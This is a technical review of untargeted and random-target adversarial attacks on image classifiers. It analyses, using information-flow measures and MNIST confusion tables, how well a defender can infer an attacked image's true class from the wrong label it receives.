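# Random untargeted adversarial attacks and the inference of the true class from the wrong label

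## Adversarial examples, and attacks with and without a chosen wrong class

An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it while a person still sees the right class. For example, an image classifier might read an altered handwritten 7 as a 9. Often the attacker does not care which wrong digit comes out, but altered 7s still tend to be classified as 9s. *Random Untargeted Adversarial Example on Deep Neural Network* (Kwon et al., 2018) calls this regularity pattern vulnerability. A defender who sees the label 9 and suspects an attack can therefore guess that the image showed a 7. How much can a defender infer from the wrong label, and what can an attacker do about it?

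Every attacked image has a *source class*, its true class before the attack; a *clean prediction*, the label the classifier gives the unaltered image; and an *output class*, the label the classifier gives after the attack. The literature uses these names inconsistently. Kwon and colleagues use "original class" for the source class, while *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) uses it for the clean prediction. The distinction between source class and clean prediction hardly matters on easy data, since LeNet, a small early network, labels 97.35% of the handwritten digits in the 2022 paper correctly. It matters much more on photographs of scenes, where ResNet-50, the most accurate network tested in that paper, labels only 54.25% correctly.

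Most of the experiments use one of four image collections:

- MNIST: greyscale handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-10: colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- ImageNet: larger photographs in 1,000 classes, some of them as close as two breeds of sled dog.
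- Places365: photographs of scenes in 365 classes.

### Scores, probabilities and labels

A neural classifier computes one number for each class, the *logit* $Z_i$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{Z_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j}},$$

which are positive and add up to 1, and the label $f(x)$ is the class with the highest probability. A clean 7 might get 0.93 for 7, 0.05 for 9 and crumbs for the other eight digits. The label is then 7, and 9 is the runner-up.

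The label alone is the *top-1* prediction. The *top-5* prediction is the five most probable classes, and it counts as correct if the true class is among them. Top-5 accuracy can be much higher than top-1 accuracy when there are many similar classes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, report 78.4% top-1 and 94.0% top-5 accuracy on clean ImageNet images for Inception v3, an image network with ordinary training.

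### Two goals for an attacker

Let $x$ be the clean image, $y$ its source class, $x^*$ the altered image and $D$ some measure of the distance between images. An *untargeted attack* succeeds when the output class is anything other than the source class:

$$\min_{x^*} D(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) \neq y.$$

A *targeted attack* succeeds only when the output class is a class $t \neq y$ that the attacker chose in advance:

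$$\min_{x^*} D(x, x^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) = t.$$

In both problems $x^*$ must also be a valid image, with every pixel value inside the permitted range.

Any image that solves the targeted problem for some wrong class $t$ also solves the untargeted problem, so the minimum untargeted distortion is the smallest of the minimum targeted distortions over all wrong classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every target and keeping the closest result. The wrong class in an untargeted attack depends on the classifier and the image rather than on the attacker's choice.

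A *random-target attack* draws the target class $t$ at random for each image and then solves the targeted problem. Kwon and colleagues call theirs a "random untargeted" attack. The name fits the motive, since any wrong class will do, but it obscures that the computation is targeted. Carlini and Wagner had already drawn targets uniformly at random from the incorrect labels as their "average case" for measuring targeted attacks.

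Some definitions use the clean prediction in place of the true class $y$. This changes the problem for images that the classifier already gets wrong. If the attack only has to make the label differ from the true class, it doesn't need to change these images. Carlini and Wagner point out that such an attack automatically succeeds on a fifth of the images when the classifier has 80% accuracy. If the attack has to move the label away from the clean prediction, it must change the image, and the new label may happen to be the correct one.

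### Distances and access

The two distances that recur are the $L_2$ distance, which is the Euclidean distance $\sqrt{\sum_i (x^*_i - x_i)^2}$, and the $L_\infty$ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, $\max_i |x^*_i - x_i|$. If every value shifts by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.1 for any image, but the $L_2$ distance grows with image size, from 2.8 for an MNIST digit (784 values) to about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072 values). How visible an $L_2$ distance is on one dataset is therefore no guide to how visible it is on another. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance perfectly measures what people notice.

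The attacks below all assume *white-box* access, which means the attacker knows the network's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients, which show how much changing each pixel value would raise or lower a given score. A *black-box* attacker sees only the outputs. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (Kotyan, 2023) describes white-box attacks as useful mainly for research, because real attackers seldom know so much. Carlini and Wagner, and later Kwon and colleagues, point out that an attacker can query an unknown network, train a substitute on its answers and attack the substitute. This method works, but an image that fools the substitute may not fool the original network, and it is even less certain to produce the same wrong label.

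### The attack methods

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM). It changes every pixel value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction raises the training loss $J(x, y) = -\log p(y|x)$:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)).$$

Their reasoning starts from a linear model. If the model has $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$, changing every input by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The change in the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, although no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this single step gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9%.

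The iterative version comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It repeats the step with a smaller size $\alpha$ and clips the image after each step, so that no pixel strays more than $\varepsilon$ from where it began:

$$x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\}.$$

This formula does not specify a wrong class. On ImageNet, the attack often made the network confuse one breed of sled dog with another. Kurakin and colleagues wanted more interesting mistakes, so they replaced $y$ with a target $t$ and the plus sign with a minus, making each step lower the loss for $t$. They chose as the target the class to which the network gave the lowest probability on the clean image, so a dog might be classified as an airplane. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* also described a one-step attack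 with a random target. Li and colleagues later compared the three rules under the names in the table.

| Name | Class that guides the steps | Direction of the loss | What settles the output class |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | the class to leave | up | the classifier and the image |
| L-FGSM | the least likely class on the clean image | down | the clean image's own probabilities |
| R-FGSM | a class drawn with equal chances from all but the clean prediction | down | the draw |

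The last column describes successful attacks. A targeted attack that reaches its limit on steps or distortion before succeeding can leave the image in its source class or in a third class.

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is close kin to iterative FGSM. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x_k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, y))\big),$$

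where $S$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Unlike the basic iterative method, PGD usually starts from a random point near $x$, and the attacker can run it from several such points and keep the worst result. When Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around single images, the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better solutions.

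*DeepFool*, from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looks for the smallest $L_2$ change that alters the clean prediction. At each round it treats the network as linear around the current image. For every other class $k$ it then estimates the distance to the boundary with the clean prediction $c$,

$$\frac{|f_k(x) - f_c(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f_k(x) - \nabla f_c(x) \rVert_2},$$

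with $f_k$ here the classifier's score for class $k$. It steps straight towards the nearest boundary and repeats until the label changes, with a small overshoot (2% in the original experiments) to get across. The procedure is greedy and carries no guarantee of finding the true minimum. Even so, its changes to MNIST digits on LeNet were about a fifth the size of those FGSM needed.

Carlini and Wagner's method is slower and more exact. In its $L_2$ form it minimises

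$$\lVert x^* - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x^*) - Z_t(x^*),\, -\kappa\big).$$

The second term shrinks as the target's logit overtakes all the others, and it stops shrinking once the target leads by $\kappa$, so a larger $\kappa$ produces a more confident mistake but requires more distortion. A search over $c$ finds a small value that still produces the wrong label. For an untargeted attack, the second term instead shrinks as the logit of any wrong class overtakes that of $y$. The method became known for breaking defensive distillation, a way of training networks that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

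FGSM and PGD increase the loss as far as they can within a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, so they do not strictly solve the least-distortion problems given earlier. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method instead look for the smallest change that works. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient attacks into these two families, fixed-budget and minimum-norm. The type of attack can affect the output class, because a minimum-norm attack can stop just past the first boundary it crosses, while a fixed-budget attack may continue into another class's region.

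### Which of these attacks are still standard

These attacks date from 2014 to 2017. FGSM is now used as a minimum check. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats a model that fails against it as not robust in any meaningful sense, and Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, notes that FGSM understates how vulnerable a network is in the worst case. PGD is still in regular use. Durgule runs it for 20 steps with three random restarts, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it the standard benchmark attack.

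Researchers now usually rank defences with AutoAttack, a package of four attacks that Croce and Hein released in 2020 and that needs no tuning. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), it is the standard tool of RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its parts: an untargeted variant of PGD, a targeted variant of PGD, a targeted minimum-norm attack called FAB, and the black-box Square Attack. A benchmark of this kind reports the share of images that a network still labels correctly. The score does not include which wrong labels the other images received, so the field's routine testing yields little information about them.

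Lists of attacks still include DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method, but both have faster successors. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes DeepFool as quick but missing the smallest perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner's method as very accurate but computationally intensive. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that versions of the same attack from different libraries could give significantly different results, so a result with one version of DeepFool may not hold for another.

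### What a defender may want to know

A defender may only want to *detect* an attack by sorting altered inputs from clean ones. *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a benchmark for this task using FGSM, its iterative version, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's method. A perfect detector would flag the false 9 but would not identify what the image really showed.

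A more ambitious defender wants the classifier to be *right despite the attack*. Mądry and colleagues express this as a min-max problem: choose the network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average loss when an attacker picks the worst permitted change $\delta$ to every image,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} J(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks they tried. When a network resists an attack, it still labels the attacked 7 as a 7, so there is no wrong label from which to infer the true class.

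*Naming the source class from the output class alone* is a separate task, in which the defender has the wrong label and perhaps nothing else. Li and colleagues record which clean predictions led to each output class in earlier attacks. For a new attacked image, they look up its output class and name the most likely origin. They measure *retrieval accuracy*, the share of attacked images for which the answer matches the clean prediction or, in a separate count, the source class. The lookup requires some way of detecting attacks first, because an untampered image labelled 9 is most probably a 9. It also ignores the pixels and the other scores, so a defender who can use those too should do at least as well.

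Kurakin and colleagues described a similarly named effect, *label leaking*, that has a different cause. They trained networks on FGSM images and found that the networks then labelled FGSM images more accurately than clean ones. They attributed this to the attack formula, which uses the true label and alters the image so regularly that a network can learn to recognise the alteration. The network uses this clue in the pixels to give the right label. The effect vanished with iterative attacks and with attacks that did not use the true label.

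## Theory: why some wrong classes are favoured, and how much a wrong label reveals

Attacked 7s tend to come out as 9s for a geometric reason. Each class occupies a region in the space of all images, and an attack that makes the smallest change possible moves the image into the nearest wrong region. This explanation is exact for a linear classifier and approximate for a deep network. The numerical examples and worked cases below are original calculations that illustrate the formulas, not results from the cited papers.

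### The distance to each wrong class

A linear classifier computes the score of class $k$ as $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x + b_k$, where $w_k$ holds one weight for each pixel value and $b_k$ is a constant. Take an image with source class $y$ that the classifier labels correctly. Class $k$ draws level with $y$ when the gap $f_y(x) - f_k(x)$ shrinks to zero. Adding $\delta$ to the image changes the gap by $(w_y - w_k) \cdot \delta$, which can be no larger than $\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_2 \lVert \delta \rVert_2$. The shortest change that closes the gap therefore has length

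$$d_k = \frac{f_y(x) - f_k(x)}{\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_2}$$

and meets the boundary at a right angle. DeepFool uses the same ratio, with gradients in place of weights.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the region of class $y$ as a polyhedron in which each face borders one other class. A least-distortion attack crosses the nearest face. Every other boundary is at least as far away, so no other class has overtaken $y$ at that point, and the output is the class $k$ with the smallest distance $d_k$ to its boundary with $y$.

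Suppose an image of a 7 scores 5 for 7, 4 for 9 and 2 for 3, and the norm $\lVert w_y - w_k \rVert_2$ is 2 for the 9 and 4 for the 3. The boundary with 9 is then $(5-4)/2 = 0.5$ away and the boundary with 3 is $(5-2)/4 = 0.75$ away, so the attack produces a 9, the class with the second-highest score. If the norm for the 3 is 10 instead, its boundary is only $3/10 = 0.3$ away and the attack produces a 3, even though the softmax probability of 3 on the clean image is only 3.5%, against 26% for 9. When the norm is large, the gap between the two scores can change quickly as the image changes, so a small step can close a wide gap.

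An attacker who wants a particular class $k$ needs a step of at least $d_k$, and sometimes a longer one. If both weight differences in the earlier example, with norms of 2 and 4, point in the same direction, then after a step of 0.75 the score for 3 equals the score for 7, but the score for 9 is higher than both. The label becomes 3 only after a step of 1.0. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) examines whether forcing a chosen label generally requires much more distortion.

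The measure of distance can also change which class is nearest. For the $L_\infty$ distance, the denominator becomes the sum of the absolute weight differences. Suppose the weights for 7 and 9 differ by 2 at one pixel, while the weights for 7 and 3 differ by 1 at each of 16 pixels. The $L_2$ norms are still 2 and 4, so the 9 is nearest at 0.5. The sums of absolute differences are 2 and 16, so the $L_\infty$ distance is 0.5 to the 9 but only 3/16, or about 0.19, to the 3. For the same image and classifier, the least-distortion attack would therefore produce a 9 in $L_2$ and a 3 in $L_\infty$.

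This reasoning applies to a single image, but it produces a pattern across a whole class when the images in that class have similar scores. In a linear classifier the weight differences are the same for every image, so if most 7s also score highly for 9, most of them will cross the same boundary. Even if most 7s become 9s, most 9s need not become 7s. Suppose typical 7s, 9s and 4s lie at positions 0, 3 and 4 on a line, with boundaries halfway between neighbours. The 7 would become a 9, but the 9 would become a 4 because that boundary is closer.

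### What carries over to deep networks

The last layer of a deep network is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers compute from the pixels. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to apply the distance formula exactly in feature space. In that space, the runner-up is guaranteed to be the nearest class if all the weight differences are equally long. But an attacker changes pixels, and a short move in feature space may require a large change to the image.

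Computing the exact distance in pixel space from an image to its nearest decision boundary is intractable for deep networks. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated it with the FAB attack, run without a limit on distortion, and compared it with the gap between the two highest scores. They tested 32 networks trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The rank correlation between the two measures was between 0.68 and 0.85 for 30 of the networks, and 0.28 and 0.43 for the other two, where 1 would mean that both measures put the images in the same order. The score gap in such networks is thus usually a good guide to how close an image is to its nearest boundary. However, the test ranked different images rather than the wrong classes for a single image, so it is only indirect evidence that the runner-up is the most likely output class.

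Long training may weaken the pattern. Ngnawé and colleagues discuss *neural collapse*, a state in which the features of all images in a class converge to one point and the class weights become evenly spaced. If the collapse were complete, every wrong class would be equally far in feature space and the geometry would favour none. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and the remaining differences between images contain the information about distance.

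A weaker form of the formula does hold in pixel space. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved it for any classifier whose scores vary smoothly with the input. For any radius $R$, a change that turns the predicted class $c$ into class $j$ must satisfy

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \ge \min\left\{ R,\; \frac{f_c(x) - f_j(x)}{\max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_p \le R} \lVert \nabla f_c(z) - \nabla f_j(z) \rVert_q} \right\}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1.$$

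The gradient difference limits how fast the gap can close, so its largest value within distance $R$ limits how much a path of a given length can close it. In a linear classifier the gradient difference is the same everywhere, so the bound is the exact distance. In other classifiers the true distance may be much greater than the bound, so the class with the smallest bound need not be the nearest. The bound can still settle some comparisons. If an attack has reached 9 at a distance of 0.5, and the bound for 3 is 0.6, 9 must be closer than 3. Hein and Andriushchenko worked out the bound for networks with one hidden layer and warned that the computation grows rapidly with more layers.

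In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) cite earlier experiments that bear on how good the linear approximation is near a real image. In those experiments, the boundary near natural images was flat in most directions and curved in only a few. They also point out that random noise seldom changes a label, which suggests that the boundary is close in a few directions and far in most. In their own experiments, which used DeepFool to estimate distances, the boundary moved closer to the images during ordinary training. They did not measure whether the order of the wrong classes also changes.

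DeepFool's estimates also have errors. In *SuperDeepFool*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023) found that DeepFool's changes to CIFAR-10 images typically overshot the boundary and often did not meet it at a right angle, as a minimal change would. When they added a step to correct the direction, the median $L_2$ distortion fell from 0.15 to 0.10. The distances to two wrong classes may easily differ by less than that error, so the class DeepFool reaches is not always the nearest.

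Shu, Xi and Kamhoua (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network's Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, reject the idea that classes occupy neat neighbouring regions. They trained LeNet ten times on MNIST, changing only the random starting point, and attacked one of the resulting networks. They found regions of adversarial examples around every clean image they studied, and these regions differed between networks. In one test on a handwritten 1, FGSM images that the attacked network labelled 2 fooled none of the other nine networks. NewtonFool images that it also labelled 2 fooled each of the others between 62% and 100% of the time. Shu and colleagues left out DeepFool and PGD because these produced too few different examples per image, so their results don't directly test the attacks that best fit the nearest-boundary account. But they do give reason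 not to assume that a class map from one network will hold for another, even one with the same design and training data.

### Attacks that do not aim for the nearest boundary

FGSM and PGD raise the training loss, and the direction in which they do so depends on all the wrong classes at once. Differentiating the loss $J = -\log p_y$ from the previous section gives

$$\nabla_x J = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k(x)\,\big(\nabla Z_k(x) - \nabla Z_y(x)\big).$$

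Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable wrong class usually has the most influence, even if another class's boundary is nearer.

In the earlier example, the image of a 7 has scores of 5 for class 7, 4 for class 9 and 2 for class 3. Suppose the weight differences have norms of 2 for the 9 and 7 for the 3, and are at right angles. The boundary with 3 is then the nearest, at a distance of $3/7 \approx 0.43$, against 0.5 for the 9, so a least-distortion attack produces a 3. A single step along the gradient leans towards the 9, because the 9 has more than seven times the probability of the 3. The label changes from 7 to 9 when the step is about 0.55 long, and to 3 only when it exceeds about 1.68. The output class of a fixed-budget attack can therefore depend on the budget as well as on the image.

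*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) uses the term *class drift* for changes in the leading wrong class during a black-box attack. This can happen when an attack only lowers the probability of the true class, because its objective does not specify which wrong class should gain probability. Other attacks, including Square Attack by default, measure progress against the wrong class with the highest current score, which ties them more closely to the runner-up. Two untargeted attacks on the same classifier can therefore have different class maps.

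### The class map as a noisy channel

Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security theory, can be used to measure how much a wrong label reveals. The field usually studies an adversary who sees a system's output and tries to guess a secret. Here the defender is the one guessing, the secret is the source class, and the system is the attack, which turns the source class into an output class.

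Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019), in *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, set out the standard model. Let $\pi_i$ be the share of attacked images that come from source class $i$, and let $C_{ij}$ be the probability that an attacked image from class $i$ ends in output class $j$. The numbers $C_{ij}$ make up the class map, and each of its rows adds up to 1. The joint probability of source $i$ and output $j$ is $P(i,j) = \pi_i C_{ij}$, and Bayes' rule gives the probability of each source class once the defender has seen the label:

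$$P(i \mid j) = \frac{\pi_i C_{ij}}{\sum_k \pi_k C_{kj}}.$$

Suppose that 80% of attacked 7s and 40% of attacked 4s are labelled 9, and that no other attacked digits are. If attacked 7s and 4s are equally common, an attacked image labelled 9 is truly a 7 with probability $0.8/(0.8+0.4) = 2/3$.

A defender who must name one class should name the most probable one. For output $j$, this succeeds with joint probability $\max_i P(i,j)$, so the best possible retrieval accuracy is

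$$V = \sum_j \max_i P(i,j).$$

No method that uses only the output label can do better. With $n$ equally common classes, $V$ is the sum of the largest entry in each column of the class map, divided by $n$. *A Graph Symmetrisation Bound on Channel Information Leakage under Blowfish Privacy* (2020) also uses this simplification. If the defender may name five classes, the five largest joint probabilities in each column replace the single largest.

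*Mutual information* measures leakage in bits:

$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j) \log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

*Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains the information an output reveals as the guesser's initial uncertainty minus the uncertainty that remains after seeing the output. For a wrong label, this difference is zero exactly when the label is independent of the true class.

### Four class maps with ten classes

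The table compares four attacks on a classifier with ten equally common classes, such as the digits. Without seeing the label, a defender who makes one guess is right 10% of the time.

| Class map | Attack succeeds | Best retrieval, one guess | Best retrieval, five guesses | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed one-to-one map | always | 100% | 100% | 3.32 bits |
| Uniform draw among the nine wrong classes | always | 11.1% | 55.6% | 0.15 bits |
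| Nine classes to one output, that output's own class to another | always | 20% | 60% | 0.47 bits |
| Uniform draw among all ten classes | 90% of the time | 10% | 50% | 0 bits |

The *fixed one-to-one map* sends each source class to its own output class. If 7s always become 9s and nothing else does, the label 9 always means the true class was 7. The label therefore removes all of the defender's uncertainty, which is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits.

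With a *uniform draw among the wrong classes*, each of the 90 possible pairs of source and output has probability 1/90. The largest joint probability in each of the ten columns is 1/90, so $V = 10/90 = 1/9$. An attacked image labelled 9 could have been any digit except a 9, and ruling out that one digit gives $\log_2(10/9) \approx 0.15$ bits of information.

The map with *one dominant output* might turn every digit except 8 into an 8, and every 8 into a 3. The label 8 then has nine equally likely true classes, while the label 3 can only come from an 8. Each of the two labels adds 1/10 to $V$, for a total of 20%.

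With a *uniform draw among all ten classes*, every source class has the same chance of producing each label, so the label gives no information about the source class. The classifier is right one time in ten, when the drawn class is the source class.

No attack can always succeed and also reveal nothing about the true class. To reveal nothing, it must produce any given label with the same probability for every source class. If the attack always succeeds, an 8 is never labelled 8, so no other digit can be labelled 8 either. The same holds for every other label, which leaves the attack no label to produce.

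The argument holds only if every label is also a possible source class. If attackers never alter pictures of window screens, an attack that turns every image into a "window screen" always succeeds, and the label reveals nothing about the source class. When all ten digits occur as source classes, there is no such class.

The least that an attack must leak also has a simple form. Let $m_j$ be the largest entry in column $j$ of the class map, and let $M$ be the sum of these entries. When the attack always succeeds, row $i$ has a zero in column $i$, and its other entries add up to 1. None of them is larger than the $m_j$ of its column, so $M - m_i \ge 1$. Adding this up over all $n$ rows gives $(n-1)M \ge n$, and since $V = M/n$ for equally common classes,

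$$V \ge \frac{1}{n-1}.$$

Drawing the target uniformly from the wrong classes reaches this minimum. If a random-target attack always reaches its target, no other attack that always succeeds can do better against a defender who sees only the label and makes one guess. The minimum is 11.1% for ten classes, barely above the 10% for a guess without the label, and about 0.1% for 1,000 classes.

The true class is easier to recover when a random-target attack often fails. Suppose the attack succeeds with probability $s$, with its successes spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, and otherwise leaves the image in its source class. The best retrieval accuracy is the larger of $1-s$ and $s/9$. At a success rate of 50%, the defender should accept the label, which is right half the time.

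### Concentration is not leakage

A class map can be concentrated in two ways. A few labels may dominate the outputs as a whole, or each source class may have its own favourite output. Writing $S$ for the source class, $O$ for the output class and $H$ for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits, mutual information is

$$I = H(O) - H(O \mid S).$$

Leakage is high when the outputs are spread out overall but predictable for any given source class.

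The one-to-one map and the uniform draw among wrong classes both produce each label 10% of the time, so a check for popular labels would not distinguish them. Yet the defender recovers every source class under the one-to-one map and only a ninth of them under the uniform draw. Li and colleagues note that their earlier work compared the frequencies of the output classes with a uniform distribution and did not try to recover the clean prediction. Such a comparison measures concentration, which by itself is not enough to determine how far a defender can reverse an attack.

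A predictable output for each source class is not enough to identify the true class either. The one-to-one map and the map with one dominant output both assign every source class a single output, but retrieval accuracy is 100% for the first and 20% for the second. When $n$ equally common classes each have one fixed output, the best retrieval accuracy is the number of distinct outputs divided by $n$.

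Highly concentrated outputs do occur in practice. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an untargeted attack that filters ImageNet photographs, replacing each pixel with a weighted mixture of the pixels around it. At the weaker of two settings, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet ended in the single class "window screen", where an even spread would put 0.1% in each class. At the stronger setting, the most common output was "swing", with 20.1%. These figures are only label frequencies, and the leakage depends on which classes the images came from. A defender could identify the true class of only about one in a thousand "window screen" images if they came evenly from the other 999 classes, but far more if they came mostly from a few classes.

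An average can also hide large differences between labels. In the map with one dominant output, the defender is certain about images labelled 3 but has only a 1/9 chance with images labelled 8. Alvim and colleagues also allow a system to be judged by its most revealing output instead of the average. On that standard, this map is as bad for the attacker as the one-to-one map, because label 3 identifies the source class with certainty. They also allow for partial credit and for penalties for wrong guesses. A defender of an ImageNet classifier might be satisfied with "some kind of sled dog", while a defender facing a large penalty for mistakes might guess only when nearly certain.

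Mutual information and retrieval accuracy can rank attacks differently too. Consider two maps in which every digit has one fixed output. In the first, the digits share four outputs, in groups of three, three, two and two. In the second, six digits share one output and the other four each have their own. The first map leaks more information (1.97 bits against 1.77) but has lower retrieval accuracy (40% against 50%). *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) proposed the chance of a correct single guess as a measure of leakage for this kind of reason. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) similarly notes that mutual information is an average that suits many uses of a channel, while an adversary may see only one output or a few. For a defender with one suspicious image and one guess, retrieval accuracy is the more useful figure.

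### What the defender must know

The formula for $V$ gives the best result for a defender who knows that the image was attacked, which class map applies and how common each class is among attacked images. A revealing label can be useless to a defender who lacks any of this information.

Suppose an attack follows the one-to-one map, the classifier makes no mistakes on clean images, and 5% of incoming images are attacked. Among images labelled 9, 95% are 9s and 5% are altered 7s, so a defender who reversed every label would be wrong 95% of the time. If a detector flags 95% of attacked images and 5% of clean ones, half of the flagged images labelled 9 are still clean. Even though the map gives the true class of every attacked image, a defender choosing between 7 and 9 for these flagged images can be right only half the time.

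The defender also has to know which kind of attack was used. If two attacks each map true classes one-to-one to wrong labels, and the maps disagree about the true class behind every label, a defender who relies on the wrong map never identifies the true class. A defender who knows only that the two maps are equally likely can reach 50% accuracy. The lookup that Li and colleagues use therefore needs examples of the same attack on the same classifier. Collecting them is practical for digits, but 1,000 classes give 999,000 possible pairs of true class and wrong label, and a modest set of examples will miss many of them.

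Finally, the frequency of each class can change the best guess. In the earlier example, 80% of attacked 7s and 40% of attacked 4s become 9s. If attacked 4s are three times as common as attacked 7s, the weights for a label of 9 are $0.8 \times 1$ for the 7 and $0.4 \times 3$ for the 4. The probability that the image was a 7 falls from 67% to 40%, and the defender should now guess 4. The relevant frequencies are those among attacked images, which may differ from those in ordinary data if the attacker prefers to alter certain digits.

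## Measurements of where attacked images land

Several groups have counted the wrong labels that attacked images receive, either to explain how attacks work or to judge how harmful the mistakes are. None tried to recover the source class, so none reported a retrieval accuracy, but the MNIST counts are complete enough to calculate one. The counts for photographs, aerial images and radar support only rougher estimates, though they cover many more networks and attacks.

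### Handwritten digits

In *Understanding and Diagnosing Vulnerability under Adversarial Attacks*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a small convolutional network on MNIST without any defence. They attacked it with 40 steps of untargeted PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each row of the table except the last two shows the percentage of one digit's misclassified images that received each wrong label. The last two rows were calculated for this report, assuming the same number of attacked images for each digit.

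| Source class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.4 | 22.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 20.7 | 39.3 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 0.0 | – | 14.7 | 0.9 | 23.7 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 33.0 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 21.8 | – | 25.0 | 6.2 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 26.0 | 11.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 4.3 | – | 0.0 | 77.0 | 0.2 | 8.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 8.1 | – | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 53.5 |
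| 5 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 38.6 | 0.3 | – | 11.5 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 39.1 |
| 6 | 13.8 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 65.8 | – | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 15.4 | 39.3 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 0.0 | – | 1.4 | 22.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 15.0 | 38.0 | 1.3 | 24.1 | 2.5 | 0.7 | – | 16.8 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 11.3 | 47.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 16.2 | 19.2 | – |
| **Best guess for the source** | 6 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
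| **Chance that it is right** | 62% | 45% | 28% | 24% | 50% | 38% | 63% | 35% | 24% | 37% |

Most of the 3s (77%) and 6s (66%) became 5s, while the 2s split almost evenly between 7, 3 and 1. The 7s became 3s more often than 9s. Of the images labelled 9, only 15% were 7s, compared with 37% that were 4s and 27% that were 5s. The rule "a false 9 is really a 7", which suits the class map that Kwon and colleagues published, would therefore fail here.

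The largest entries in the ten columns add up to 368.8, so the best possible retrieval accuracy is 36.9%, more than three times the 11.1% that a uniform draw among the wrong classes would allow. The defender reaches 62.6% with two guesses and 94.1% with five, compared with 22.2% and 55.6% for the uniform draw. The label carries about 1.04 of a possible 3.32 bits of information about the source.

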